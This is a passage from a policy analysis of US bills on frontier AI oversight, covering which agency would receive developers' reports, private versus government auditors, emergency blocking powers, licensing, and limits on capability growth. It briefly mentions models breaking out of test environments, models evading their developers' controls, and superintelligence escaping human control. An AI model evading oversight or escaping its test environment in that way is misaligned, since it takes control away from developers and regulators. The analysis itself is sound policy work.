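Other bills in the same Congress would require data center operators to report for environmental reasons. The AI Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183 in the House and S. 4727 in the Senate, would cover AI facilities above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Operators would report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the reports without confidential commercial information. The Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2026) said the reports would cover energy-related and environmental impacts. The *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 9825, would require reports on energy and water use. S. 4213 would require operators to report each year to the states on data centers with a peak demand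 of at least 25 megawatts.

None of these reports is about training runs, but the 50-megawatt threshold would cover some sites that S. 5616 misses. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the hypothetical laboratory's 40,000 chips need 60 megawatts. The laboratory's data center would have to report to the environmental agency, although it is less than half the size that would put it on the Commerce Department's list under S. 5616. The House version also counts a "connected group" of facilities together, which might include some training spread over neighboring sites.

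Energy figures would allow a rough estimate of how much computing a site had done. On the same assumptions, 200 million kilowatt-hours in a year could power about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. But the estimate would not separate training from serving customers, and an annual report could arrive months after a training run had ended.

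## Which agency would receive and check the reports

Most of the bills would send developers' reports to the Commerce Department. S. 2938 would send them to the Energy Department, and H.R. 8094 relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An office that can't check a report has to trust the developer. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory tells the government in March 2029 that its new model can't help a novice make a nerve agent. To check this, officials would need access to the model, chips to run it on, and chemists who know which steps are hard. The chemists would probably need security clearances, because a good test would reveal those steps.

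### The choice of Commerce in S. 5616

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 called for a new, independent oversight body. It would audit companies that applied for a license, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would keep its staff at a distance from the industry. The April 2024 framework left the choice open and listed four options:

- an interagency body, modeled on the committee of departments that reviews foreign investment in American companies;
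- the Commerce Department, which could draw on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security;
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information;
- a new agency, because the risks don't fit neatly within any existing agency's job.

By December 2024, the senators had chosen the Commerce Department but kept part of the interagency idea. S. 5616 would give the department 180 days to open an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The president would appoint an under secretary with national security experience to run it, subject to Senate confirmation. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

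The under secretary could also appoint up to 50 people outside the civil-service rules on hiring, pay and dismissal. This would allow salaries above the ordinary federal pay scale, which tops out at roughly $200,000 a year. A leading AI researcher can earn several times that. But the exemption would also make these specialists easy to fire, including one who found a serious problem in a model that the administration wanted released.

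The bill requires expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics but not chemistry, even though chemical weapons are one of the five risks the office would have to assess. The under secretary could add chemistry, and would need to do so for the nerve agent test.

S. 5616 authorizes $50 million but doesn't specify whether that is a yearly amount, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending law. If each of the 50 specialists cost $400,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, together they would cost $20 million a year. The schedule looks harder to meet than the budget. The office's standards, evaluation and regulations are all due within a year of enactment. If Commerce used its full 180 days to open the office, the staff would have about six months to finish them, and the Senate can take that long to confirm an under secretary.

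### Classified testing at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up its evaluation program. The department's red teams would conduct classified testing and would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Independent outsiders would also carry out classified assessments where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

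The bill sets no budget or staffing level, grants no special hiring powers, and names no one below the Secretary of Energy to lead the work. The department would have to borrow people and computers from other work. Its national laboratories could probably manage this because they employ tens of thousands of people. But a weapons physicist may not know how to break a language model's safeguards, and the department would compete with AI companies for people with that skill.

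The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include a new agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, welcomed this requirement in its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. But if the program opened on its 90-day deadline, the department would have only nine months of testing on which to base its first recommendation. Classification would also prevent most outside researchers from checking the quality of the tests.

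### CAISI and the other offices proposed in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2023 and placed within NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and role in June 2025. No statute establishes CAISI, so a later secretary could close it. The Great American AI Act draft would write it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

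The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST. NIST develops voluntary standards and doesn't regulate anyone, which is one reason companies are willing to show it their work. Bullock describes the relocated center as a regulatory agency with broad power to write rules for auditors. The center would still do some of its old work. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would develop voluntary guidelines, test frontier models and run the auditing system, so the same staff might advise a company and later oversee it.

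The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million, and would let it pay technical experts more than the ordinary scale allows. If the center spent half of the $100 million on staff at $400,000 each, it could employ 125 people. The other half would rent about 2,300 chips all year at $2.50 per chip-hour. The hypothetical laboratory trains on 40,000 chips, but testing a model takes far less computing. The current budget would cover only 37 people at the same cost per person, with nothing left for computing.

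The July FRONTIER Act would give most of this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and registrations, and license auditors. Lori Trahan's office says the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this officer. The department could fill the post quickly, but the Senate would not get to question the nominee, and the officer's job would depend on the Secretary. None of the bill's nine sections is devoted to funding.

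Hashim and colleagues found that the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and it gives CAISI a large role in setting requirements. It is unclear how much funding or staff any of the three would provide.

The AI Safety Board proposed in the Senate bill of September 2026 would be a different kind of institution, though its powers are also unclear. The best-known American safety board, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates plane crashes and recommends changes but can't order them. An AI board on that model could criticize both a developer and the Commerce Department after an incident, but another agency would still have to write the rules.

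| Proposal | Agency | Head | Staff and money | Who checks developers' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | New independent body | Not specified | Conflict-of-interest rules; no figures | The body's own auditors |
| April 2024 framework | Four options | Depends on the option | No figures | The oversight body |
| S. 5616 (2024) | New office in Commerce | Under secretary confirmed by the Senate | Staff from eight agencies, up to 50 special hires, $50 million | The office reviews tests that developers run |
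| S. 2938 (2025) | Energy Department | Secretary of Energy | No figures | Government testers, with outside experts where feasible |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | CAISI, in Commerce but outside NIST | Director appointed by the Secretary | $100 million a year, higher pay for experts | Licensed private auditors, and CAISI's own tests |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce | Under secretary appointed by the Secretary | No funding section | Private auditors, with a license needed for the top tier |
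| Revised FRONTIER Act; MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Unclear | Unclear | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | New regulator in Commerce | Unclear | Unclear | Government evaluators inside companies |

### Private auditors

Companies' safety claims still rest entirely on their own evaluations or those of outside testers they picked, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The Obernolte–Trahan proposals would keep private testers but license the most important ones, the independent verification organizations.

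Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly audit for large developers checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework. For very large developers, a licensed organization also judges whether the precautions are good enough. A very large developer that promised to test its model once a year, and did so, would pass the audit, but the licensed organization could still conclude that one test a year was too few.

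The organization could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. The July bill would require a licensed organization only for the biggest companies, while the June draft would have required one for every large developer.

A licensed organization would have to judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model would pass if it was likely to produce $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble, and it seems odd to leave the decision to a private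 firm that the developer has hired.

The developer would normally choose the organization and pay its fees. Bullock expects a similar arrangement in Illinois's AI safety law to start a "race to the bottom" in which auditors compete to give their clients the least trouble, but thinks federal rules could prevent this. The June draft would have CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of auditors' funding, minimum audit standards, and granting and revoking licenses.

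The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress takes a lighter approach. It would let laboratories pay evaluators registered with Commerce, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would prohibit a bonus for a favorable report, but a laboratory that disliked its report could still hire a different evaluator the following year. The risk of losing a client would put unusual pressure on evaluators because there are so few laboratories. Khan estimates that there are about five at the frontier, and an evaluator with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left.

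The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, report every year on the market for these auditing organizations and their independence from the AI industry. The office could warn Congress if auditors were becoming too close to their clients, but Congress or the under secretary would have to address the problem.

A better remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers had the regulator assign auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, pay the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants also cut their pollution.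 Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, but the auditors' incentives are much the same. Congress could have Commerce collect a fee from each very large developer and assign it an auditing organization for, say, three years.

Trahan's office argues that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can pay market salaries, and they would keep their staff when a new administration took office. But Khan points out that somebody would have to build this industry from scratch, and suggests that with so few laboratories, the government might be faster and more independent doing the assessments itself.

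### Government evaluators inside companies

Under the SAFE AI Act, if the hypothetical laboratory reported that its model had failed the nerve agent test, an on-site government evaluator could repeat the test that week or ask why the laboratory's chemists had tried only three prompts. The laboratory couldn't replace an evaluator who asked awkward questions.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it limits how long each one stays so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators stationed at a laboratory would also be tempted to go and work for it, because it could offer them a much higher salary. Congress could require evaluators to wait before taking a job with a company they have inspected, though that would make recruitment harder.

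Placing 15 evaluators at each of five companies would take 75 people and, at $400,000 each, cost $30 million a year, well within the $100 million proposed for CAISI in June. Hiring them may be harder than funding them. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay its biggest problem, but the government would need much of that time to recruit.

OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate each model before release, but that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan raised the question of whether CAISI would have the capacity to do this. The check would work only if the agency had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. For example, if five laboratories each released six models a year and each evaluation took one team six weeks, the government would need four teams to test all 30 models, and with only two it would miss nearly half.

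Government evaluators also depend on the administration that employs them. A White House that wanted a model released quickly, or disliked a particular company, could pressure them more easily than it could pressure a private auditor.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers asked the Senate to require independent auditing under government standards. Either arrangement could provide this. A few days earlier, Sen. Adam Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in his newsletter, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organizations, so the monitors would be private. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, favors a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks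 to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

The two approaches could work together. Government evaluators could test for weapons risks, which requires classified knowledge, and private auditors could check whether the company had followed its own procedures.

### Commerce, Energy, the FTC or a new body

Commerce's main advantage is that it has already started this kind of work. CAISI tests AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security knows the chip trade and has collected reports from developers. The bureau met President Biden's 90-day deadline for its first survey but never finished a permanent rule.

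The department's more recent record is mixed too. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it for everyone. Bullock writes that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes. Bullock also doubts that Lutnick, who has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety, would make the work a priority. In early December, members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China, which the bureau's export controls are supposed to prevent.

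Energy is the strongest candidate for the nerve agent test and others like it. Its laboratories have cleared scientists, secure buildings and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and they already study how people might build weapons of mass destruction. Its weakness is administration, and the Government Accountability Office has kept its management of large contracts and projects on a list of high-risk programs since 1990. A testing program is much smaller than a nuclear cleanup, but it also takes administrative work to receive reports, meet deadlines and write rules for companies.

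The FTC is good at catching companies in false statements, so it is well suited to checking the public disclosures in H.R. 8094. It could, for example, build a case against a developer that claimed its model had passed a test it never took. But the FTC lacks weapons scientists and classified laboratories, and its cases can take years, which is too slow for responding to a 72-hour report of stolen weights. Facebook agreed to an FTC privacy order that became final in 2012, and the commission's $5 billion penalty for violating it came in 2019.

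A new agency could hire staff specifically to receive and check the reports. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). But setting up an agency takes time, and AI developers can release several generations of models in a year. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later with many staff from existing agencies.

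An independent agency might also be easier for a president to control than its supporters hope. FTC commissioners serve fixed terms so that no president can easily control them, but Trump fired the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

The expertise is spread across agencies, and other bills would spread the work further. Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Trump's June executive order put the National Security Agency in charge of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. S. 5616's use of borrowed staff is a sensible answer. Commerce could receive every report and send the nerve agent question to Energy's chemists, as long as the law gave Energy money for the work and a deadline to answer.

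### Whether an agency that promotes AI can police it

By statute, the Commerce Department's job is to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. A 2025 executive order also directed it to promote exports of American AI systems. An official who found a dangerous flaw in a leading model might therefore work for a Secretary who was promoting that model's sale abroad.

Congress has faced this problem before, with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and licensed its reactors, and critics argued that it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its licensing work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its research and promotional work went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

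That history counts against Energy as well as Commerce. Energy also partners with leading AI developers through its Genesis Mission, a program launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The FTC has no comparable duty to help AI companies grow, and a new regulator needn't have one.

Rep. Sara Jacobs argued for the SAFE AI Act by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Having government employees do the evaluations addresses that concern, but they would still work for the Commerce Department, which promotes the industry. Separating them from Commerce completely would mean either giving up the department's head start or moving CAISI's staff to a new agency.

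Congress could get much of the benefit of a new agency without creating one by giving the regulator within Commerce a Senate-confirmed head with a fixed term, its own budget and no promotional duties. It could also require the regulator to send its findings to Congress and the Secretary at the same time. The June draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, but the Secretary of Commerce would still have chosen its director.

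## When a report becomes a request for permission

Suppose a laboratory tells the government in February 2029 that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that it still plans to release the model in March. Some bills would only let officials publish the report or ask for more information. Others would let them delay or forbid the release, or refuse a license the laboratory needs.

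A law that requires a license makes the developer wait until officials approve the model, while a law that only lets officials forbid a model allows the developer to go ahead unless they object in time. An overworked agency would therefore hold up every model under a licensing law but let nearly every model through under a law that only lets it object.

| Proposal | What the government could do | Test | If the agency does nothing |
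|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 (2026) | Publish disclosures and pursue false ones | None for safety | Release goes ahead |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Demand materials and test the model | Whether the developer cooperates | Release goes ahead |
| AI Safety Board bill (September 2026) | Examine the model for 45 days before release | Unclear | Release apparently goes ahead after 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Ask a court to block the model | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Release goes ahead |
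| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead |
| Senate negotiators' bill (September 2026) | Block certain models | Under discussion | Unclear |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Review the model for up to 90 days, then forbid release | Weapons and cyber risks that the developer has not sufficiently reduced | Release goes ahead |
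| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | Set safety standards, block release, limit the growth of capabilities | Government standards, or unacceptable danger | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Grant or refuse a license for each model | Unclear | No release |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Grant or refuse a license | Safety programs, including testing | No license |

### Publishing a report or asking for more

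Under H.R. 8094, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a developer for a false disclosure, but it could not stop one that truthfully disclosed a dangerous model. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act gives developers more protection by forbidding any government to use a report to regulate the company that sent it.

Outside emergencies, the FRONTIER Act mostly lets officials ask for more information. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat a surprising result. If the developer's licensed auditor found its precautions inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The auditor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. But no clause expressly requires the developer to fix the problems the auditor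 found. It could receive an unfavorable opinion, publish a redacted version of the assessment and still release its model, unless the danger amounted to an emergency.

Under the act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing requirement, but it is closer to registration because the act gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

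### Testing without a pass mark in S. 2938

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing program and hand over the materials it requests. The text doesn't require the department to finish a test before release, and it sets no score that a model has to reach, though Biometric Update reported that the bill would force developers to submit models for testing before they could put them on the market.

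If the department found that the laboratory's model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it would send the laboratory a formal report on the risk. The laboratory could still release the model immediately. The department would also develop recommended precautions, but the bill doesn't require developers to adopt them.

Officials could still delay a release by repeatedly requesting materials such as training data. The bill doesn't limit the number of requests, and a developer that hasn't answered one is out of compliance and can't deploy. Each request would have to be necessary for the program, so a court might eventually stop this, but the developer would have lost weeks by then.

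The ban on deployment also doesn't match the program's dates. The ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the department would have 90 days to set up the program. The ban would then continue after the program expired in seven years. Read literally, the bill would forbid every release before the program started and after it ended. A court would probably avoid that result, and Congress could prevent it by giving the ban and the program the same dates.

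Hawley and Blumenthal treat testing as preparation for stronger rules. In its plan for permanent oversight, the department would have to recommend licensing requirements and certification procedures based on the test results. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks and could escape human control. The bill names nationalization as one of those options.

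### Forty-five days with the AI Safety Board

The Senate bill of September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board would give the board access to a model for 45 days before release. Even if the board can't refuse permission, this would delay any developer that had planned to release sooner. The board could use the time to repeat the nerve agent test, ask the laboratory to strengthen its safeguards, and warn other agencies if the laboratory declined.

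Forty-five days is enough for a team that already has its tests, computers and security clearances, but it is a short time to invent a test for an unexpected ability. Access would also be less useful if the laboratory could keep changing the model during that time, because the board might examine a different version from the one customers received.

### The review in S. 5616, step by step

S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four co-sponsors, contains the most detailed review procedure. The new Commerce Department office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it and send in the results with written notice that it intended to deploy the model. The Under Secretary in charge could then decide whether to start a review.

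In a review, officials would apply a standard scoring guide to the results, decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it had met the bill's other requirements. They could ask for more materials. If the laboratory finished training in November 2028 and the office accepted its notice on December 15, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
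| Office accepts the notice | December 15, 2028 |
| Office finishes its review | March 14, 2029 |
| Office announces the result, including any refusal | March 19 |
| Laboratory strengthens its safeguards and requests a re-review (date assumed) | April 2 |
| Office finishes the re-review | June 30 |
| Office announces the new result | July 5 |

The laboratory could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. If the laboratory appealed on March 26, the Secretary would have until June 24. The bill doesn't mention the courts, but federal law generally allows a company to challenge an agency's final decision in court.

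The Under Secretary may refuse only because of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that the developer has not sufficiently mitigated. The Under Secretary must explain any refusal, which would help the developer fix the problem.

The bill does not expressly require the laboratory to wait for the result. It bars deployment only of a model the Under Secretary has already prohibited, so the laboratory could have its notice accepted on December 15 and release the model on December 16. If the Under Secretary then prohibited the model in March, the laboratory would probably have to cut off access through its own servers, because the definition of "deploy" includes providing access. But if it had published the weights, thousands of people might already have copies.

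The Secretary could probably fix this, because the bill allows regulations that set timelines for the developer's duties. A rule requiring an accepted notice at least 95 days before release would cover the full review and the five days for announcing the result. Congress would do better to write the waiting period into the bill, since the whole procedure depends on it.

The 90 days begin when the Under Secretary accepts a notice, and the bill doesn't define acceptance. With a waiting period in place, an understaffed office could gain time by calling notices incomplete. The office also can't begin a review without a notice or a request for re-review. If users found a way around a model's safeguards two months after release, the office would have no clear way to reopen the case.

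### A moving baseline

The baseline in S. 5616 is what a person could do without a "covered" frontier model, so it includes any model below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

In the earlier toxin example, the new model raised the number of steps novices could complete from two to six. If a freely available model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations already let them complete five, the new model would add only one step instead of four. As developers learn to train more capable models with the same number of operations, the baseline will rise, and a frontier model with the same dangerous skill will look safer.

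This makes some sense, because blocking a model does little good if anyone can download one that is nearly as dangerous. But a rival's model above the threshold would not raise the baseline, even if it also helped with six steps and millions of people were using it. The office could refuse the laboratory's model while the rival's equally dangerous one stayed on sale.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

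The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier developer's model if any of these presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would not require developers to get approval before release. The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that let existing business customers keep using the nerve agent model but blocked new users until the laboratory added a filter for chemistry questions.

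The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and lasting at most 45 days. The developer would first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decided that the danger left no time. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, in which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

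A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding based on current facts. Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on March 5, 2029, and a final one on April 16. The laboratory would have to stop on March 5 but, except on constitutional grounds, could not challenge either order in court until April 16, six weeks later. The final order would run until July 15 unless the Secretary renewed it or a judge set it aside.

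A judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff, but may reject the advice. The laboratory can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for letting Commerce intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit may be looser than it sounds, because the bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or very large losses. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" means the harm itself must be close, and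 a court might agree. Congress should specify in the bill which reading it intends, because the two would give Commerce very different powers.

The Secretary also needs to learn of the danger in time to act. This laboratory is too small to need a licensed auditor, who would refer the danger to the Secretary, so the Secretary might first learn about the nerve agent result from the model report on the day of release. The strong emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would work much better with the advance notice in S. 5616.

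The act would also take some power away from the government. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not cite such a risk to force another withdrawal through export controls, like the withdrawal of Anthropic's model in June 2026. It could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army, and a company that doubted the stated reason would have to challenge it in court.

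Rep. Ted Lieu's bill takes a similar emergency approach. Roll Call reported that it would require companies to have a "kill switch" so they could carry out a shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to include a timeline for compliance but does not require companies to build a way to shut down quickly.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's draft bill would also reserve blocking for emergencies, but a court would make the decision. According to the Politico account that Bot Mutiny relayed, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's evasion of its developer's controls.

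The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, so they don't explain why critics thought Anthropic's draft so much weaker, although they made headlines such as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The list of causes matters more, because Politico's list for Anthropic's draft omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the FRONTIER Act includes. If Politico's description is right, the government could not use Anthropic's bill to block a model for helping a novice make a nerve agent.

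The procedure in Anthropic's draft is also much harder for the government. Hashim reported that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. The model would keep running until the department won, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it stops before the developer goes to court.

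Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. He also argued that it would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, objected that the federal rules could not change as the technology did. The draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe.

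Calvin's point about the judge's instructions is strong, and one added clause would answer it. His comparison with existing law is harder to assess. State courts can sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone, but the person asking usually has to show that serious harm is likely, which would be difficult for a new kind of model. The draft would replace this uncertain remedy with a clearer but demanding one.

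An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and told Politico that the company had been advocating them since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change the draft after the criticism. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other objections, according to Hashim.

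The case for involving a judge early is reasonable. The withdrawal of Anthropic's model in June showed how quickly an administration could act against one company. Hashim thinks the draft reflects that experience, and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. A judge could protect a company from an unfair order without making the public wait for a full trial. For example, Congress could let the department stop a model for seven days, or longer if a court extended the order.

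### A duty of care in the Senate talks

In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

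Under a duty of care, a developer would decide for itself whether its precautions were good enough, without needing anyone's permission, though the government or a court might later disagree. This suits risks that officials can't list in advance, but it gives the developer little certainty before release, and a judgment after a disaster comes too late for the victims. A power to block releases would address that last problem only if officials saw the model beforehand.

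The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Important details were missing, including whether a model would stay off the market during a court challenge.

### From the 2023 licensing framework to the MONITOR Act

The one-page Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to get a license from an independent body. To hold a license, a company would have had to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework set no deadline for deciding on applications.

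In April 2024 Romney and three colleagues proposed licensing frontier models in tiers. Officials might have approved a low-risk model for open release, but a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. S. 5616, which the senators introduced eight months later, replaced the license with the optional review. If officials failed to act, the developer could now release the model, whereas the earlier plan would have kept it off the market.

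Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act returns to licensing. Hashim and colleagues report that each advanced model would need approval before release. Licensing each model is a closer check than the 2023 framework's licensing of companies, because a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. But it requires a new application for every release, so the deadline for each decision matters more. With no deadline, the regulator could block a model indefinitely without having to defend a refusal.

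### Safety standards and limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards that the government sets. The Secretary of Commerce could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs called these powers "targeted" at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promised due process for companies.

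The most unusual provision would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, require a company to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could also apply to the inputs a company uses to develop frontier models. No other bill in the table would clearly let the government slow an entire line of research before anyone had found a dangerous model.

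A limit on inputs is easier to measure than a limit on capabilities, but it controls less. If CAISI limited a company to tripling the operations in its training runs each year, the company could go from 2 × 10^26 operations in 2028 to 6 × 10^26 in 2029. If its methods also became six times as efficient, matching the 2029 model with 2028 methods would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations, 18 times as many as the company used in 2028. To keep that increase to tenfold, CAISI would have to limit the growth in actual operations to a factor of about 1.7.

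A limit on capabilities would avoid this calculation but would require a reliable way to measure them. Test scores can jump when a model learns one missing skill, and a company can't always predict the scores before training. The word "specify" also suggests that companies might propose their own limits, which would do little to restrict them if CAISI had to accept whatever they proposed.

The act would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research, in which models design and test their successors without people. How much the oversight requirement slowed a company would depend on the level CAISI set. One committee could approve each large training run, but spending five minutes checking each of 10,000 experiments a day would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts.

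A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct CAISI to track how well AI systems research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. CAISI would need these measurements before it could set a sensible limit, so Congress could usefully pass the monitoring bill first or combine the two bills.

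### Whether reports matter without a power to act

Supporters of stronger powers argue that a report changes little if the government can't act on it. Jacobs said companies currently write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Schiff compared AI with social media, where he said Congress had left companies to regulate themselves and failed the public.

The argument is strongest against H.R. 8094, under which an honest developer could publish an alarming test result and continue as before. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, even setting aside emergency orders, because that bill requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework. If a developer promised in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce that promise, and the published framework would then have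 the effect of a ban.

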